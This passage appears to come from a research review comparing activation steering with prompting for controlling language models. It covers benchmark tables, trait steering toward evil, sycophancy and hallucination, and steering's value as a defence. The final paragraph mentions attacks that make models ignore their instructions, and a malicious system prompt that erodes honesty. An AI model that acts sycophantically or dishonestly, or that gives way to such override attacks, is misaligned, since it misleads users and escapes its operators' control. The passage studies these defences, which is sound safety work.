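| Concept | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Relevance | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Fluency | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

A-PSR's win came entirely from its concept score, and it did worse than the prompt on the other two scores. AxBench also doesn't test knowledge, mathematics, bias or refusal, so a method can get worse in all of these areas without losing any points.

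Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement over FLAS. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts and found that it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to outperform prompting. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500, and in their tests it did worse than the tailored prompt even on an AxBench-style score.

Another criticism, from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), is that the benchmark's concepts are often very narrow and are not organised by subject or level of detail.

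### Does the result change for character traits?

Steering compares better with prompting when the target is a character trait. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They matched the two methods on coherence rather than trait strength, adjusting the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as those from a prompted model. The table gives the average trait score out of 100.

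| Model | Prompt | A-PSR | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

A-PSR performed about as well as the prompt in the Llama models and better in Qwen, while the simple average did far worse. But the study measured only one side effect, coherence, and told the judge to ignore whether an answer was correct. It also steered toward the bad traits, so the results don't show how well A-PSR would suppress them.

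*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) likewise found that steering equalled or beat prompting on personality and misalignment traits. But averaged over all its targets, steering scored 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompting scored about 80 and about 88. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that its method beat prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion, but not on AxBench.

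### When might steering still be the better choice?

An operator can adjust the strength of steering continuously, which a prompt doesn't allow. This advantage has good support, since A-PSR reached higher concept ratings than the tailored prompt, and an operator can turn the steering down when the side effects are too large. But Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each prompt, so their results don't show how finely an operator could control behaviour by rewording the prompt.

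A steering vector also takes up no space in the prompt, though none of these studies measures how much that helps. The saving is probably small for a single behaviour, since a 100-token instruction fills less than 0.1% of a 128,000-token context window. Some steering methods also add their own overhead. FLAS, for example, adds a network of 98 million parameters to the 2B model.

Operators can combine steering with a prompt. On IFEval's formatting rules, Gemma 2 9B followed 86% of instructions with a prompt alone and 93% when Heyman and Vandeputte added single-layer steering, with almost no change in coherence. Mistral 7B's share rose from 62% to 86%, but its coherence fell by 6 points out of 100.

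The most important case for safety is when a user gets the model to ignore its instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to suppress chosen concepts withstood attacks that defeated a prompt with the same purpose. Herbster and colleagues' steering also restored much of a model's honesty under a malicious system prompt. These results support using steering as a second line of defence, but the suppression result doesn't show how much ability the model kept. An operator would still need to compare steering with the best available prompt under the same attacks, at the same rate of success, and measure how much ability is lost on harmless requests.
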